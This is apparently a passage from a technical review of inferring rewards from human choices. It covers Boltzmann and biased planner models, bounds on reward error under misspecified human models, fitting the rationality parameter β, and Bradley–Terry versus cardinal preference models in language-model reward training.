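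Learning the planner improved on the Boltzmann assumption by 9.8 points with known rewards and by 6.7 without them. The 6.7-point gain had little to do with biases, since it came almost entirely from the demonstrators without noise, for whom assuming perfect choice worked about as well. With noisy demonstrators, the gain was one point, so the network seems mainly to have learned whether a demonstrator was noisy. Known rewards made more difference, raising the average score for the two noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards from about 76 to nearly 99.

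All these scores are limited by the network, which plans only approximately. To measure the effect, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation suited to a perfect planner. The score for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1, from 86.9 for the planner learned with known rewards and 88.5 for the one learned without them. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for each of the five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it did not account for any of their biases. But it scored only 8.7 with the plain Boltzmann demonstrator. In these gridworlds, ignoring a bias often did little harm, but ignoring noise could reduce the score to almost nothing, which favours using some noisy model.

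Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. They expected better planning networks to change this, so the 2019 figures are weak evidence of what current networks could achieve. They also considered it risky to assume a specific bias. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, when the student had underestimated how long the work would take.

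An observer who knows a person's bias can learn more about that person's preferences than if the person were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist mistakenly takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one the optimist prefers.

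### When a small modelling error becomes a large reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) directly studies whether a better model of people always leads to a more accurate inferred reward, which the gridworld scores don't show. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

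Their first result resembles Skalse and Abate's finding that nearly Boltzmann behaviour can yield a badly wrong reward, but the mechanism is different. Suppose a driver can choose any speed and the observer sees a single trip at 57.3 kilometres an hour. The driver follows the Boltzmann model almost exactly, except that if they have a particular, unusual reward, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to drive within a tiny band around 57.3. The band can be so narrow that this quirk hardly changes the overall probabilities, so the model's error is close to zero. But to anyone who knew about the quirk, the trip would be overwhelming evidence for the unusual reward. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model misses this and may infer a completely different reward.

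Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observations and any error in the choice model, however small, there can be a person whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. They consider the case contrived, because the person has to behave oddly at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see.

Their second result gives a condition that rules out such people:

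expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

The condition requires the logarithm of each choice probability, for both the person and the model, to curve downwards with a curvature of at least c as the reward weights change. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a weight rises can't become more likely again as the weight rises further. Because the formula bounds the squared distance between the rewards, halving the bound on the distance itself requires reducing the model's error to a quarter.

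Many natural biases seem to meet the condition, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates it. Christiano and colleagues' model, which assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, also violates it if the gap in reward can be large. As the gap grows, the probability of choosing the worse answer levels off at 5 per cent, but a logarithm that curves downwards, as the condition requires, can't level off after falling.

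Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that any such error can lead to an unrelated reward. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, including ones with large rewards and penalties that cancel out, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward and that the curvature condition holds. Their bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of up to 8.9. By comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to all four actions has a divergence of only 1.39 from a person who always takes the same one.

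The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In simulated gridworlds, demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued later rewards, and small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in a simulated version of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad.

Hong and colleagues also used human data from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' pooled trajectories and used it as a stand-in for the true human. They then gave the observer a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred reward.

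This is modest evidence about people. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the model at one end of the series was an exact copy of the supposed human, so the error there had to be small. The test suggests that the inferred reward improves gradually along the series, but it doesn't show that an observer could find models along it without already having a copy of the person.

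### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Adjusting β is a much smaller change than replacing the model. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this helps with three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and stopping a robot partway through its movement. They compared the usual default of β = 1 with a value fitted separately to each kind. To fit β, they gave the person four known rewards to pursue and collected five responses for each.

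When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model and made many mistakes, the fitted β led to much better rewards than the default and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low.

The commuter with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 shows why. Suppose β is 0.834 and the observer sees five trips. B appears more often than A by chance in about one in seven such records. If B leads by one trip, an observer with the right β gives odds of 2.30 to 1 in favour of the rival hypothesis, in which the rewards of A and B are swapped. An observer who assumes that β is 5 gives odds of 148 to 1. One who assumes 0.2 gives odds of only 1.22 to 1, so a few more trips can correct the mistake.

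Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that the true reward best explains a perfect chooser whatever β the observer assumes, but they leave out the sum in the Boltzmann formula. If the commuter always takes A and the observer sets β to 0.834, the wrong rewards of 2, 0 and 0 fit better than the true ones, because they give A a probability of 0.726 instead of 0.616. The observer still learns that A is the best route, so the advice to guess low remains reasonable when the aim is to find the best option.

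In the next simulations, people had systematic biases. Fitting β helped when they undervalued later rewards or paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In many cases, an observer who knew the exact bias did far better than one who only fitted β.

The inference failed for two different reasons. The Boltzmann model couldn't fit extremely optimistic behaviour well under any reward. It fitted extremely short-sighted behaviour well, but nearly every reward fitted equally well, so the observer couldn't tell which was right. A modeller who checked only the quality of the fit would detect only the first problem.

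β also affects which questions a robot should ask. One might expect a demonstration always to be more informative than a comparison, because the person picks from far more options. In the simulations this was true only when β was high. A person who chooses almost at random from a huge set will usually pick something that reveals little about the reward, whereas a robot can offer two options that differ in exactly the way that matters. A robot with the wrong β may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and then misread the answer.

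The human evidence comes from seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be harder. They fitted β on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the robot chose what to ask. The study supports using different values of β for hard and easy kinds of feedback, at least when one kind has been made hard deliberately.

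Researchers still use this framework to combine different kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses Jeon and colleagues' scheme to describe six, including numerical ratings and corrections.

### Language models and the order of answers

The wrong choice model may do less damage in training language models if the reward model only has to rank answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it is enough to learn a reward that ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. For example, if a reward model selects which of a language model's three answers to show, scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same selection as scores of 100, 1 and 0.

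Their argument makes few assumptions about annotators. An annotator has to be right at least half the time, and more often when the gap between two answers is larger. Both the logistic curve and normal noise meet this condition, so the argument is close to Shah's minimal view applied to pairs.

Sun and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, from that answer alone, and uses the classifier's output as a score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, and report that the classifiers were effective. Because the researchers controlled the noise, the runs test how well the methods work under it, not which curve human annotators follow.

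The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the general argument suggests, because it applies only if the reward model agrees with more than 85 per cent of the annotators' choices. In an example from the same paper, annotators choose the better answer between 67.5 and 84.3 per cent of the time, depending on their ability and on how much the answers differ. Even a perfect ranking would agree with the annotators no more often than that, so the guarantee wouldn't apply, though ranking may still work well.

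Inferring a reward also requires the answers to have a shared order of preference. But annotators might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No reward can put these answers in order, whatever curve converts reward differences into choice probabilities. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate both this requirement and the assumption that choices depend only on differences in reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out a more general probabilistic reward model and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case under particular assumptions about the distributions.

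### When the size of a difference matters

To weigh risks, a machine needs the sizes of rewards as well as their order. Suppose a language model can give a diagnosis that is right 90 per cent of the time, or advise the user to see a doctor. A correct diagnosis is worth 2 and the advice is worth 1. If a wrong diagnosis is worth 0, diagnosing has an average value of 1.8 and is the better choice. If a wrong diagnosis is worth −20, diagnosing has an average value of −0.2 and the advice is better. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases. Standard training from human feedback maximises an average reward, so it also depends on the sizes of the rewards.

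Comparisons reveal the size of a gap in reward only through the choice model, which converts the percentage of comparisons an answer wins into a gap. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the true rewards, up to an added constant, if the logistic curve is correct and the reward changes smoothly with the features of an answer. The percentages are reliable on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, because 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. But training sets typically have only one comparison per pair of answers, so the winner's percentage is 100%. The logistic curve then fits best when the gap is infinite, and only what the network has learned from similar answers keeps the gap finite.

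*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no algorithm that learns only which answer is better can always find the language model that its developer would prefer. In its main example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Another makes two small improvements in style, each worth 0.2. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far better overall. The theorem assumes that annotators never choose at random. If their choices were noisy, an observer could infer something about the size of an improvement from the percentage of annotators who preferred it, but only if the observer knew the right curve relating the two.

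Such trade-offs occur in ordinary training. The same paper tracked 100 test examples while training a language model with direct preference optimization. The average result improved, but results on 27 per cent of the examples got worse. Training had favoured some prompts over others without any data on which mattered more.

The paper's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such prices in total, though nobody paid them. A model trained on the prices predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. Part of that advantage may come from learning the scale of the prices, since comparisons don't determine the scale of reward.

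The paper also argues against the logistic curve because the prices cluster more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic distribution. This evidence is weak because the prices reflect both the random error in people's judgments of a given pair and the variation in true gaps from one pair to another, while the Bradley–Terry model describes only how the random error varies.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores are close to the true ones, it also accurately predicts preferences between pairs of answers. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can rank every answer correctly and still get all the gaps between their scores wrong.

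The sizes of reward differences also matter when training combines different people's choices. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer answer X, by 1 unit each, and 40 strongly prefer Y, by 5 units each. The Bradley–Terry model gives X the higher reward because it wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. But if the aim is the highest average benefit, Y is better by 1.4 units per person, so the inferred reward has the wrong order as well as the wrong sizes.

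Asking for prices doesn't fully solve this. People with more money can offer more for the same improvement, so *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* suggests dividing each annotator's prices by how much those prices typically vary. This puts everyone on a common scale, but someone who cares intensely about every answer then counts no more than someone who barely cares about any of them.
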